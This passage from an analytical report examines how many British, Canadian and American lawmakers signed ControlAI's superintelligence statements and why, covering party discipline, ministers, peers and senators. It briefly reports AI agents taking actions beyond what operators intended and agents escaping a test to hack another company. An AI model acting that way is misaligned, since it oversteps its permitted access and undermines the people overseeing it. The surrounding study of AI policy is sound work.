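If each of the slightly more than 160 meetings had been with a different lawmaker who did not yet support the campaign, a conversion rate of 48.5 per cent would have produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so, more than a third of the total, must have come some other way. Emails from constituents explain only a few of these, and colleagues who had already signed may have recruited many of the rest. Briefings may have started that recruitment, but a conversion rate does not measure it.

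The rate also does not apply to Parliament as a whole. Even if each of the 160 meetings was with a different member, ControlAI met fewer than one in ten of the 1,683 members across the five chambers. The rest include members who ignored its messages, members who declined, and members whose staff never passed the messages on. Most of them would presumably be harder to persuade than those who accepted, but nobody has tried to measure how much harder.

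Growth of the British list has also slowed. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report*, which covers the period to January 2026, gives more than 110 supporters, or about eight a month from December 2024. The campaign added at most 15 in the next three months. In late July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as more than 125, as did ControlAI in August. Perhaps the lawmakers most open to the message had already signed. Staff may also have turned to legislation, where an existing supporter who tables an amendment helps more than a new signatory.

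### Canada

Canada is ahead of or behind Britain depending on how one entry is counted. On 3 June 2026, ControlAI listed 13 Canadian supporters: eight MPs who signed for themselves, four senators, and Martin Champoux, who signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois MPs. The Bloc won 22 seats at the 2025 election, but one of those winners, Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay, is listed separately as an independent. That leaves 21 Bloc MPs if no other seat changed hands.

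Counting all 21 gives 29 MPs and four senators, or 33 in total. This fits ControlAI's claim of more than 30 Canadian supporters, which would be hard to reach from the June list any other way. The sign-on rate in the Canadian House of Commons is then 8.5 per cent, higher than in the British Commons. Counting only the people named gives a rate of 2.6 per cent, well under half the British rate.

The higher figure is the share of MPs whose support somebody has declared, while the lower one is closer to the share who decided to sign as individuals. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to individual lawmakers' willingness, although some Bloc MPs would no doubt have signed anyway. Senators signed at a higher rate than MPs if only named people are counted, but at a lower rate if the whole Bloc is. Only four senators are on the list, and a single signature changes the Senate's rate by almost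 a percentage point.

The eight MPs outside the Bloc are four Conservatives, three Liberals and the independent, so the two largest parties each have only a few signatories.

ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months. That is about 27 per cent of the 448 members of the two chambers, a far larger share than in Britain. lgonza gives lower numbers, 89 lawmakers in about six months and 100 in about nine. The difference may come from slightly different dates or different ways of counting meetings.

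By any of these counts, Canada had fewer signatures per briefing than Britain. It had 13 named supporters for 120 briefings, or about one for every nine. Including the whole Bloc raises the total to 33, or roughly one for every four. Britain had 125 for about 160 briefings, or more than three for every four. The stronger Canadian text could account for some of this gap, and timing could account for more. In May 2026 lgonza described the Canadian call for a prohibition as a new campaign, so ControlAI may have held many of its briefings before there was anything to sign. Canada was also still near its first ten or so names, which were the hardest to get in Britain.

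### Germany, the United States and the European Parliament

In April 2026, ControlAI's unfinished page listed one German supporter, Matthias David Mieves. Miotti reported in March that the number of lawmakers briefed in Canada and Germany combined had risen from about 50 to more than 100 in two months. Most of these were probably Canadian, since lgonza's figures put Canada alone at 89 after six months, so only a dozen or two may have been German. With so few briefings, one signature is too little evidence to judge how willing members of the Bundestag are to sign.

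Ted Lieu's is the only American signature in the first table, and he signed before ControlAI had briefed anyone in Congress. By May 2026, ControlAI's staff had met 18 of the 535 members of both houses (3.4 per cent), along with aides in more than 90 offices. The group's American page gives a single total of more than 100 "members of Congress and staff", which makes the number of lawmakers look larger than it is.

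Sponsoring a bill to ban superintelligence is the closest equivalent to signing a statement. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* names three lawmakers behind the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Yassamin Ansari. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, so its sponsors acknowledge something close to extinction risk. These three are 0.6 per cent of the 535 members of Congress, but this is a minimum because others may have added their names since the bill appeared in late September.

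Sponsoring the bill also commits a lawmaker to much more than signing the British statement does. The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, halt advanced AI development until the department was fully staffed and had safety rules, and punish some reckless violations with up to 20 years in prison. A member of Congress could believe that superintelligence threatens human survival and still object to any of these measures. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the effort as one by leading progressives, whereas the British list includes several former Conservative ministers. A Republican who shares the concern might be unwilling to join a bill that Sanders leads.

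The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call for a prohibition was open to politicians everywhere, so it would be a useful common measure if someone had counted the legislators who signed. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* mentions "several British and European parliamentarians" among the signatories, but does not give a number or say whether they belonged to the European Parliament or to national ones. ControlAI reports no briefings in the European Parliament, so no sign-on rate is available for that chamber.

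### Differences in effort and wording

ControlAI has put more work into Britain than anywhere else. The next table divides signatures by staff-months, the number of staff who brief lawmakers multiplied by the months they have spent doing so.

| Country and date | Signatories | Lawmakers briefed | Staff | Months | Signatories per staff-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 5 May 2026 | 125 | About 160 meetings | About 3 | 16 | 2.6 |
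| Canada, 3 June 2026, named people | 13 | More than 120 | 1 | About 10 | 1.3 |
| Canada, 3 June 2026, with all Bloc MPs | 33 | More than 120 | 1 | About 10 | 3.3 |
| Germany, April 2026 | 1 | No separate figure | 1 | Not published | – |
| United States, May 2026 | No campaign statement | 18, plus aides in over 90 offices | About 1.2 | About 9 | – |

Whether Canada ranks above or below Britain again depends on the Bloc entry. The measure also treats every month alike, although campaigners spend the first months finding contacts and can later draw on earlier supporters. The campaigns' staff differ too. Samuel Buteau, who leads the Canadian work, spent more than ten years as an AI researcher and worked with Yoshua Bengio at Mila, the AI institute in Quebec. His background may have helped in particular with the Bloc, which supplied the largest group of Canadian signatures.

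The statements also differed in wording, as British signatories endorsed regulation and Canadian ones a prohibition. A letter sent to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in September 2026 gives some idea of how much this matters. According to Stan, it asks Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, which makes it much closer to the Canadian text. More than 70 MPs and peers signed it, or about 5.0 per cent of Westminster's members. That is about three-quarters of the 93 at Westminster who had signed the regulation statement by May.

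For a comparable request, Canada's rate across both chambers was 2.9 per cent counting only named signatories and 7.4 per cent counting the whole Bloc. The British figure falls between the two. Stronger wording therefore does not seem to have put off most of the British lawmakers who were willing to support the campaign, but the comparison is flawed because the letter benefited from almost two years of briefings and came after a summer of alarming AI incidents. Four of the five signatories Stan names (John McDonnell, Zac Goldsmith, Arlene Foster and Robin Butler) had also been on the May list, while Floella Benjamin had not.

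Institutions could also affect the counts before anyone reads a statement. A lawmaker who worries about party leaders or donors can decline a meeting or send an aide, and is then not counted in the conversion rate. ControlAI has met few American members in person, which might reflect such caution. It might equally reflect that congressional offices have large staffs and routinely use them for such meetings. Only a record of who refused, and why, could distinguish the two explanations.

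ControlAI's opponents are even harder to count. lgonza found at least 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1. But these records cover ministers, while ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers and peers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose. British backbenchers may have signed partly because the industry was lobbying ministers instead. If so, the signing rate reflects the industry's choice of targets as well as backbenchers' freedom.

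Names listed on a public page are fairly reliable, because a lawmaker who had not agreed to be listed could complain. Press reports of the "more than 125" total add little evidence, since the number originates with ControlAI. The conversion rate is the least reliable figure. It comes from a campaign with an interest in showing donors that briefings work, and from authors who acknowledge ties to that campaign and relied partly on private communication with its staff. Only the percentage is reported, without the number of lawmakers it is based on, so outsiders cannot recalculate it or break it down by chamber.

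Even an accurate signature count overstates how active supporters are. lgonza credits the briefings with 20 public statements about extinction risk from superintelligence, or about one for every six signatures. Eleven MPs, a quarter of the number on the May list, co-sponsored a March 2026 amendment that would let ministers order AI systems shut down in an emergency.

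## Records from the British and Canadian Commons: backbenchers and ministers

The counts don't include the signatories' positions. Position matters a great deal in a Westminster-type parliament because most ministers are also MPs and must, by convention, defend government policy in public. If institutions shape signing, almost all the signatories should come from outside the government, and as far as the public record shows, they do. But most backbenchers haven't signed either, so this convention can account for only a small share of the MPs who haven't signed.

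### Ministers and their aides

Collective responsibility affects a large part of the Commons. British law caps the number of ministers there at 95. Roughly 45 more MPs work as parliamentary private secretaries, unpaid aides who keep a minister in touch with the backbenches. They do not formally belong to the government, but under the Ministerial Code, the prime minister's rulebook, they are expected to vote with it, and an aide who rebels is likely to lose the job. Ministers and aides together make up about 140 MPs, or 22 per cent of the House. In Canada, ministers, secretaries of state (junior ministers) and parliamentary secretaries made up roughly 77 of the 343 MPs in mid-2025, also 22 per cent.

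Ministers may not contradict the government, but they may say publicly that AI worries them. In the week of 30 November 2026, Times Radio asked Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about an expert who lay awake over the possibility of human extinction. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he replied, according to LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*. He then turned to other risks and said that the long-term answer was to build the technology in Britain. A backbencher with the same worry could have signed ControlAI's statement that day, but Narayan could not, because its signatories press the government, including him as AI minister, to introduce regulation it has promised.

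The remark took little courage that week, since the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had just told MPs that AI might move beyond human control. Ministers had previously been more guarded. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), a written answer to an MP, described "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but said people must take the possibility seriously. In a May 2026 exchange on Westminster Brief, an MP asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, given warnings of existential risk comparable to nuclear threats. The minister pointed to existing rules on the use of AI and to new powers over chatbots. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told the House in September that AI agents had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended", but he began with growth and better public services. A minister's absence from ControlAI's list is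 therefore no evidence of their beliefs.

A rough calculation shows how much collective responsibility might lower the sign-on rate. If none of the 140 British office-holders can sign, the 44 signatures came from 510 MPs, and the rate rises from 6.8 to 8.6 per cent. The other 466 MPs outside the government had not signed, though some are opposition front-benchers, who have to follow their own party's line, if more loosely. In Canada the rate for named MPs rises from 2.6 to 3.4 per cent. Britain's rate is about two and a half times Canada's either way. Because office-holders make up the same share of both chambers, collective responsibility does not help explain why one has more signatories than the other.

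### What the whips leave alone

Whips send MPs a weekly notice of business, underlined up to three times to show how much attendance matters, and can later check the published record of how each MP voted. This routine doesn't cover campaign statements, and the heavy penalties are for votes. In July 2024, Labour suspended seven of its MPs for backing an amendment against a limit on child benefits. One of them, former shadow chancellor John McDonnell, is also on ControlAI's list. No MP is known to have faced a comparable penalty for signing the AI statement.

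British MPs also often sign statements, usually in the form of early day motions. One MP submits the motion, nominally for debate on some early day, and others sign it. Friends of the Earth used one in its Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005 and called for a climate change law. According to lgonza, 412 MPs signed, or 64 per cent of the House. Ministers and government whips do not normally sign such motions, and their aides are expected to avoid any that embarrass the government. If this kept about 140 MPs from signing, four-fifths of the others signed.

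In the British system, a campaign can collect the signatures of nearly every MP outside the government, and ControlAI has collected 44. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign asked MPs to sign a motion, which sits among hundreds of others on a parliamentary list, while ControlAI displays its supporters' photographs. The campaigns differ even more than the requests. Friends of the Earth had 120 to 150 staff and got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs about a subject that nearly everyone had heard of. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent a little over 10,000 emails. The Big Ask shows how many MPs will sign when constituents press them, and the low number of AI signatures suggests that something other than the whips is holding most backbenchers back, many of whom have never met with ControlAI.

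Up to 20 Canadian MPs may jointly second a private member's bill or motion, but their House has nothing quite like the early day motion, which British MPs sign routinely. Adding their name to an outside campaign may therefore seem a bigger step for Canadian MPs than for British ones, though nobody appears to have tested this.

Backbenchers who want to do more than sign a statement can introduce a private member's bill, which is a bill from an MP who is not a minister. Governments tolerate these bills because they control most of the timetable, and a bill without their support usually runs out of time. MPs often propose them to raise awareness of an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Such a bill lets a backbencher disagree with the government in detail and on the record in the chamber, without threatening to defeat it.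 An MP with this outlet gives up less by voting with the party, and whips have less reason to object to the disagreement.

### Which MPs rebel

Research on British rebellions suggests which government backbenchers should be most willing to sign. *The Rejected, the Ejected, and the Dejected* (Benedetto and Hix, 2007) studied Labour votes against Tony Blair's government between 2001 and 2005, when it had a majority of more than 160. It found that MPs with little left to hope for from the leadership, because they had lost ministerial jobs or never been offered one, were more likely to rebel. A prime minister cannot use the prospect of promotion to keep MPs loyal if they no longer expect it.

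The effects of careers and opinions are hard to separate because prime ministers tend to dismiss people who disagree with them and pass over those they expect to be awkward. Former ministers may therefore rebel partly because they always held different views, and might have voted the same way even if they still hoped to return to office.

Slapin, Kirkland, Lazzaro and colleagues (2018), in *Ideology, Grandstanding, and Strategic Party Disloyalty in the British Parliament*, studied rebellion as a way for MPs to get noticed. They collected Commons votes and speeches from 1992 to 2015 and estimated where each MP stood within their party. MPs at the ideological edge of a party were loyal in opposition but became more likely to rebel once their party was in government. They also drew attention to their rebellions by speaking about them, which they would have had less reason to do if they had only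 been voting their convictions. An MP who votes against their own government's bill clearly shows supporters where they stand, whereas an opposition MP who votes against it is doing what the whips want.

Both studies concern votes, which are riskier for an MP than signatures. If their findings also apply to signatures, signatories from the governing party should include many former ministers and MPs from the edge of the party. Opposition signatories need not be rebels, because calling on the government to keep its promise suits an opposition party.

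### The signatories' posts

The table covers the Labour, Conservative and Liberal MPs who are named in published accounts of the campaigns or whose posts matter to the comparison. It does not include everyone on the British list.

| MP | Party | Side of the House | Ministerial career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Sobel | Labour and Co-operative | Government | None |
| John McDonnell | Labour | Government | None; former shadow chancellor |
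| Kim Johnson | Labour | Government | None |
| Anneliese Dodds | Labour | Government | Development minister until February 2025 |
| John Whittingdale | Conservative | Opposition | Former culture secretary |
| Desmond Swayne | Conservative | Opposition | Former development minister |
| Steven Guilbeault | Liberal (Canada) | Government | In cabinet until November 2025 |
| Jonathan Wilkinson | Liberal (Canada) | Government | In cabinet until May 2025 |
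| Judy Sgro | Liberal (Canada) | Government | In cabinet until January 2005 |

None of the nine is known to have held a government post when they signed, though most of the exact signing dates are unknown. Guilbeault is the closest to an exception, because he was still a minister when ControlAI began its Canadian briefings. But he almost certainly signed as a backbencher, since lgonza described the Canadian call for a prohibition as new in May 2026, about six months after Guilbeault left the cabinet. Dodds probably also signed as a backbencher, because she left office about three months after ControlAI began work in Britain.

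Six of the nine are former ministers. The three from Britain are weak evidence, because ControlAI advertises its best-known supporters, including Dodds and Whittingdale, and journalists also prefer familiar names. The three Canadians, Guilbeault, Wilkinson and Sgro, are more informative. They were the only Liberals on the June 2026 list, so nobody picked them out for their careers. If a quarter of Liberal backbenchers were former ministers, three chosen at random would all be former ministers only about once in 64 tries. The true share may be higher or lower, and three people are a very small sample, but Benedetto and Hix found the same pattern among Blair's rebels.

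Strong conviction would explain these former ministers' signatures just as well. Guilbeault resigned over an agreement with Alberta that opened the way to a new oil pipeline, and Dodds resigned over cuts to overseas aid. Both had shown, before anyone asked them about AI, that they would give up office for a cause. Guilbeault and Wilkinson are also former environment ministers, used to arguments about global dangers that governments can only deal with together. In terms of the decision rule, the list doesn't show whether the former ministers signed because the party penalty (L) had fallen or because their conviction (C) was always high.

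The September letter to Burnham fits the same pattern. More than 70 MPs and peers signed it, and about a fifth of them (15, according to Stan) were former ministers. But many people enter the Lords after serving as ministers, so the share among MPs alone could be much lower. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that Darren Jones, who held senior office under Keir Starmer, wrote a separate open letter to the prime minister and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, urging the United Nations to intervene in the development of superintelligence. A serving minister would probably not write to his own prime minister that way.

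McDonnell and Johnson belong to Labour's left-wing Socialist Campaign Group, so they match the MPs whom Slapin and colleagues describe. Sobel and Dodds are closer to the party's centre. Swayne is on the Conservative right, but his party was in opposition, so he was not defying it by asking a Labour government for regulation.

Canada's complete list also allows a small test of the theory that opposition MPs sign more. Based on the seats each party won in 2025, three of 169 Liberals signed (1.8 per cent), against six of 174 opposition MPs (3.4 per cent), counting Martin Champoux of the Bloc Québécois as one name. The Liberal total includes all of the 77 or so office-holders, none of whom signed. Without them, the Liberal rate is three of 92 (3.3 per cent), so government backbenchers were about as willing as opposition MPs to sign as individuals. Adding the other 20 Bloc MPs on whose behalf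 Champoux signed brings the opposition to 26 names, or 14.9 per cent.

### From a signature to a bill

Sobel took the first legislative step on 18 March 2026, when he submitted an amendment known as NC12 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with ControlAI's help. The amendment includes an emergency power to shut down data centres as well as AI systems. According to lgonza, the power could be used when there is a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, a serious loss of national security or severe large-scale harm to human life. Ministers would also have to report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI.

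Eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs, including McDonnell and Swayne, co-sponsored the kill switch amendment. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* shows that it defines superintelligence in exactly the same words as the Canadian pledge. These MPs therefore endorsed the more alarming definition that the British statement had avoided, though not the Canadian demand for a ban. The amendment would give ministers an extra power, so supporting it was a mild form of dissent, but the government still rejected the idea, according to Mondaq. The House had not considered the amendment by May, and Sobel later encouraged the Lords to take it up in the autumn.

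Although 44 MPs had signed the statement, only eleven put their names to the amendment. One reason may be that an amendment to a government bill can lead to a whipped vote. Another may be that nobody pressed the others to sign, since an amendment does not need dozens of sponsors. The drop from 44 to eleven does not show how many supporters would back out under pressure.

On 8 September, Sobel followed this with a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it and invited parliamentarians to adopt it. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law when the chamber is usually busy. UK Parliament's *Order Paper for Monday 26 October 2026* (2026) allots up to 20 minutes to another such motion, enough for one speech in favour and one against. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit developing, deploying or operating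 superintelligence and create powers to monitor it. The bill would also create criminal offences with large fines or prison sentences, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government refused its support on the same day, though it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security. This makes the letter of 11 September better evidence of backbench freedom than the original statement. Labour MPs who signed the letter could not defend signing by pointing to the manifesto, because they were asking the prime minister to back a bill that his government had rejected three days earlier. Signing was therefore dissent in Kam's sense. Labour politicians signed alongside Conservatives, Liberal Democrats and members of the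 Scottish National Party, but the government did not change its position on the bill.

The House scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for Friday 13 November. It is unclear what happened to it that day. A Ten Minute Rule bill normally waits behind other private members' bills, and if time for debate runs out before its turn, a single MP can block it by calling out "object". Mondaq had described the bill as unlikely to progress much further. By then, it had already given the press a reason to ask the government for its position and supporters something specific to rally behind, which is most of what such bills can achieve.

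Six days later Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, led a debate on the risks of advanced AI in the Commons chamber. He obtained it through backbench business, time that a committee of backbenchers, rather than the government, allocates. He called for binding rules on the most powerful systems and for Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek international cooperation. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described it as the chamber's first on the subject. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had announced a debate for the evening of 26 October, but it probably did not go ahead, because Lake himself called the November debate the first.

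MPs had already debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating room where they cannot call a vote. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025) records that Iqbal Mohamed, an independent, opened the debate. Neither he nor Lake risked much. Mohamed has no party whip, and Lake implied that his small party was proud of him when he put Plaid Cymru "at the forefront of this vital conversation". Sobel had more to lose as a member of the governing party, and he took the campaign furthest.

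MPs who have stopped waiting for promotion can also work through committees. The House elects most committee chairs by secret ballot, so they owe their posts to colleagues more than to party leaders. Liam Byrne, a former Labour minister who chairs a committee, published a report on AI safety in November. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange he had with the prime minister two weeks later about AI systems that advance faster than people can make them safe. He could do more in that exchange than by signing a statement. Counting signatures will miss MPs like him if they do not also sign.

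### The reasons MPs give

Sobel gives his reasons in *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, which The House published shortly before he introduced the bill. He starts with OpenAI's admission that its AI agents had escaped a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. He argues that nobody would control a superintelligent system once it existed, and that it would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. He concedes that his bill may not produce an international agreement but expects it to make the government "reckon with the threats on our doorstep". Introducing the bill is close to Mayhew's position-taking, except that Sobel hopes it will change policy.

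He mentions extinction once, as a warning from scientists and company heads. The rest of his case concerns national security. His Commons speech was similar. Pinsent Masons quotes him on "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and on the need to "take back control", a slogan from the campaign to leave the European Union. The bill likewise defines superintelligence by its capacity to defeat or evade human authorities and thereby damage British security, so an MP can support a ban without predicting human extinction. Lake spoke of future generations, hacked companies and breached government systems, and attributed the warning of an "existential threat" to an engineer who had left Anthropic.

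This way of arguing probably makes signing less risky by reducing the harm from seeming alarmist (A). A backbencher who faces mockery can point to the threat of cyber-attacks, which the government itself takes seriously. Because signatories can argue this way, a signature on an extinction-risk statement is weak evidence that they expect extinction.

Little is known about why MPs decline to sign. The early warnings to García Martínez about the word "extinction" came from people predicting what others would do. ControlAI's accounts come from meetings that MPs agreed to attend, and an MP who thinks the idea is silly can ignore the invitation without explaining why. The reasons on record therefore come almost entirely from supporters, who also want to persuade their colleagues.

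### Who talks to ministers

The gap between ministers and backbenchers may also reflect whom they meet. Of the 530 ministerial meetings that lgonza counted, 314 were at the department responsible for technology, or about five a week. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 of them, more than the 28 for everyone outside the industry combined. ControlAI had none at that department.

Ministers have good reason to meet the companies they may regulate, and lgonza accepts that the meetings are not in themselves evidence of undue influence. But the meetings complicate the comparison between ministers and backbenchers, because a minister who has heard mainly from industry might refuse to sign even without collective responsibility, while a backbencher who has heard mainly from ControlAI might sign even if the whips were stricter.

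Former ministers offer a partial check on whether hearing the industry's case deters lawmakers from signing, because they remember what they heard in office but are no longer bound by the convention. Viscount Camrose, AI minister in the last Conservative government and now on the opposition side of the Lords, must have heard that case many times, and he supports the campaign. He is only one peer, but his example suggests that knowing the companies' arguments need not deter a lawmaker who is free to sign.

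## Records from appointed chambers: the House of Lords and the Canadian Senate

Camrose and the 43 other peers on ControlAI's May 2026 list never face voters, so in theory they should sign more readily than MPs. Comparing two chambers of the same parliament is a cleaner test than comparing countries, because members of both chambers received the same request from the same campaign. The raw counts gave the prediction little support, but they were not adjusted for members' parties, former offices or levels of activity.

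### Tenure and appointment

Life peers and Canadian senators cannot lose their seats for annoying a party leader or a donor, but someone had to choose them first. British party leaders nominate most party peers and can pick people who are unlikely to embarrass them. An independent commission has chosen most new crossbenchers since 2000. According to the Electoral Reform Society's *Party over Principle* (2015), over 70 per cent of peers took a party whip, and a quarter of the political appointees since 1997 had been MPs. Many peers therefore arrive with long experience of party discipline.

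Peers can also lose things other than their seats. Some hope for ministerial office, and many have jobs outside Parliament because the Lords pays no salary. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat signatory, declares in debates that he advises the law firm DLA Piper on AI regulation. An employer or client could in principle pressure a peer as a donor does an elected politician, though nothing suggests this happened to Clement-Jones.

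Canadian prime ministers used to appoint senators for their past and expected service to the governing party, according to the IRPP, a Canadian policy institute. In January 2014 Justin Trudeau, then in opposition, expelled the Liberal senators from his party's caucus. As prime minister he set up an advisory board that shortlists applicants who are non-partisan, know how Parliament works and have a record of leadership. The board also considers the Senate's diversity. The prime minister still makes the final choice. The first senators chosen this way arrived in 2016 and sat as independents. Many joined the Independent Senators Group (ISG), because speaking time, committee seats and offices depend on belonging to a group.

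### How independently appointed members vote

The political scientist Meg Russell has done the most thorough research on the Lords. The removal of most hereditary peers in 1999 left the chamber almost entirely appointed. Russell (2010), in *A Stronger Second Chamber*, argues that this seems to have strengthened it, though many people had expected the reverse. But that strength came mainly from party blocs. The government lost 283 whipped votes in the Lords between November 1999 and the 2005 election, and more than 90 per cent of those defeats depended on the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats voting together. If every Labour peer who voted had sided with the government, it would have avoided only eight of the defeats. At least one Labour peer rebelled in 26 per cent of whipped votes, not much more than the 21 per cent for Labour MPs in 2001–05.

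Rewards and punishments do not easily explain this loyalty in a chamber where the whips are so weak. Russell's *Parliamentary party cohesion* draws instead on the social psychology of how people conform in groups. If she is right, the party penalty in the decision rule (L) does not fall close to zero when a lawmaker gains a seat for life. A peer may hesitate to sign a statement that their friends on the same benches find silly, even if no whip would object.

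Crossbenchers have no party to conform to, but they also vote much less often. In whipped votes from 1999 to 2005, their average turnout was 10 per cent, and they changed the result of only 50 of 806 votes. Johnston and Pattie's *Parties and crossbenchers voting in the post-2010 House of Lords* also found low turnout, and few votes in which there were enough crossbenchers to help Labour defeat the coalition government. They can affect the result on issues they care about. The BBC's *Doing the sums* describes a 2012 government defeat over housing benefit in which 58 crossbenchers voted against the government and 11 for it.

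The Canadian reforms let researchers compare the same chamber before and after. For *Birds of a Feather*, VandenBeukel, Cochrane and Godbout (2021) collected every recorded Senate vote from 2011 to 2019 and calculated how often each senator voted with the government's leader or representative in the chamber.

| Senators | Votes with the government, 2011–15 (Conservative government) | Votes with the government, 2015–19 (Liberal government) |
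|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Over 96% | 21.5% |
| Liberals, outside the party's caucus from 2014 | 2.8% | 78.3% |
| Independent Senators Group | – | 83.4% |

Voting became less uniform in every group, including the Conservatives, whose internal organisation had hardly changed. Yet the ISG backed the Liberal government more often than the former Liberal caucus did, and Trudeau's appointees backed it most, at 84.8 per cent. He may have chosen people who already agreed with him. Senators also hesitate to block bills that the elected House has passed, so they may vote for the government without agreeing with it. The Senate records how each member voted in only about 10 to 15 per cent of its votes, and senators tend to request a recorded vote when they want to highlight a disagreement.

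The reformed Senate amended a fifth of the bills that the Commons sent it in 2015–19, a higher rate than in any other parliament for a century. McCallion (2022), in *From Private Influence to Public Amendment*, also found it more willing to amend bills. But the Commons rejected at least some of the changes to 14 of the 23 amended bills, and the Senate gave way each time. VandenBeukel and colleagues expect a clearer test of independence when a different party takes office, but the Liberals have governed ever since.

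These studies probably understate appointed members' freedom to sign a statement. Signing does not obstruct the elected chamber, so a senator who defers to the Commons on bills need not refuse to sign for that reason. The studies also suggest that members who are free to disagree with the government often don't want to.

### Which peers and senators signed

ControlAI does not list its British supporters' parties, so the next table classifies the 44 MPs and 44 peers on the May list by their known affiliations. The shares for MPs are based on the seats each party won in 2024. The shares for peers are approximate because the groups' sizes changed during the campaign. They are based on 210 to 230 Labour peers, 240 to 280 Conservatives, about 75 Liberal Democrats and 150 to 180 crossbenchers.

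| Party or group | MPs who signed | Share of its MPs | Peers who signed | Approximate share of its peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 6.1% | 8 | 4% |
| Conservative | 3 | 2.5% | 17 | 6–7% |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 1.4% | 3 | 4% |
| Crossbench | – | – | 9 | 5–6% |
| Bishops | – | – | 2 | 8% |
| Other | 15 | 33% | 5 | – |

The "other" peers include Lord Wigley of Plaid Cymru; Baroness Foster, an unaffiliated peer who once led Northern Ireland's government; and two peers who have moved between groups.

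Small parties explain why MPs as a whole signed slightly more often than peers. All eight Green and Plaid Cymru MPs elected in 2024 signed, as did five of the nine from the Scottish National Party, and these parties have almost no peers. Within the three largest parties, about 5 per cent of MPs and of peers signed.

That average combines opposite patterns in the two parties. Conservative peers signed at more than twice the rate of Conservative MPs, as theory predicts, while Labour peers signed at a lower rate than Labour MPs. This may be because the Conservatives have so few MPs that many must serve on the opposition front bench, while Labour has hundreds of backbenchers, including left-wingers whom its leaders would be unlikely to appoint to the Lords. But the numbers are so small that either gap could be due to chance.

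At least 19 of the 44 signatory peers have been British ministers or government whips, including 13 of the 17 Conservatives. Lord Browne was defence secretary and Baroness Evans led the House of Lords. Three others, including Foster, held office in devolved governments, and Lord Butler headed the civil service. A similar pattern appears among the Canadian Liberals who signed, but the evidence is weaker for the Lords, because governments often send former ministers there and give posts to sitting peers. It is impossible to say whether former ministers were unusually willing to sign without knowing how many of the other peers have held office.

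Eight of the signatories, including Camrose, entered the Lords through inherited titles. They faced removal under a government bill that MPs were still voting on in September 2025, according to Beyond the Vote's *House of Lords Reform*. Their position resembled that of elected members about to retire, who in theory should be more likely to sign. The 1999 reform let 92 hereditary peers stay, so about 9 per cent of them signed, compared with roughly 5 per cent of other peers. However, many of the eight had competed for their seats in by-elections among hereditary peers, so they may have signed because they were more active than the average member.

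ControlAI lists four Canadian senators: Tony Loffreda and Kim Pate of the ISG, Colin Deacon of the Canadian Senators Group, and Mary Jane McCallum, a Conservative. None had been an MP or a federal minister. All four came through Trudeau's appointment process, but so did more than four-fifths of the Senate, so there is at least a 40 per cent chance that four senators picked at random would all have done so. The senators' rate of 3.8 per cent is barely above the 3.4 per cent of Canadian MPs outside the government who signed as individuals, a gap equivalent to less than half a senator.

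### Active and nominal members

Many members of the Lords seldom take part, and counting them lowers its sign-on rate. Left Foot Forward (2015) reports Electoral Reform Society figures for the 2014–15 session, when 45 per cent of crossbenchers took part in ten or fewer votes, compared with 8 per cent of party peers. If the same shares are inactive today, and all the signatories are active, excluding inactive members changes the rates as follows.

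| Members | Rate among all members | Rate among active members |
|---|---|---|
| House of Lords | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Peers from the three largest parties | About 5% | About 5.5% |
| Crossbenchers | 5–6% | About 10% |

Active peers signed at about the same rate as MPs, 6.8 per cent, and the crossbenchers among them signed at nearly twice the rate of party peers, as theory predicts. When office-holders are excluded, however, the rate for MPs rises to 8.6 per cent, while the rate for active peers, without the 30 or so ministers and whips in the Lords, rises only to about 7.3 per cent.

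Active membership is the better denominator for comparing willingness, since a missing signature from a peer who never comes to Westminster is hardly a refusal. But votes are a poor measure of activity. UK Parliament's *Members' Voting Records* for 2017–19 show that the Bishop of Oxford voted in 2 of 138 divisions, although he sat on the Lords' committee on AI at the time. The holder of that office is also on ControlAI's list. Signatories who rarely vote would also have to be excluded, which would lower the adjusted rate. The ideal denominator would be the number of peers who attended during the campaign and whom ControlAI had approached, but no such count exists.

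### The January 2026 debates

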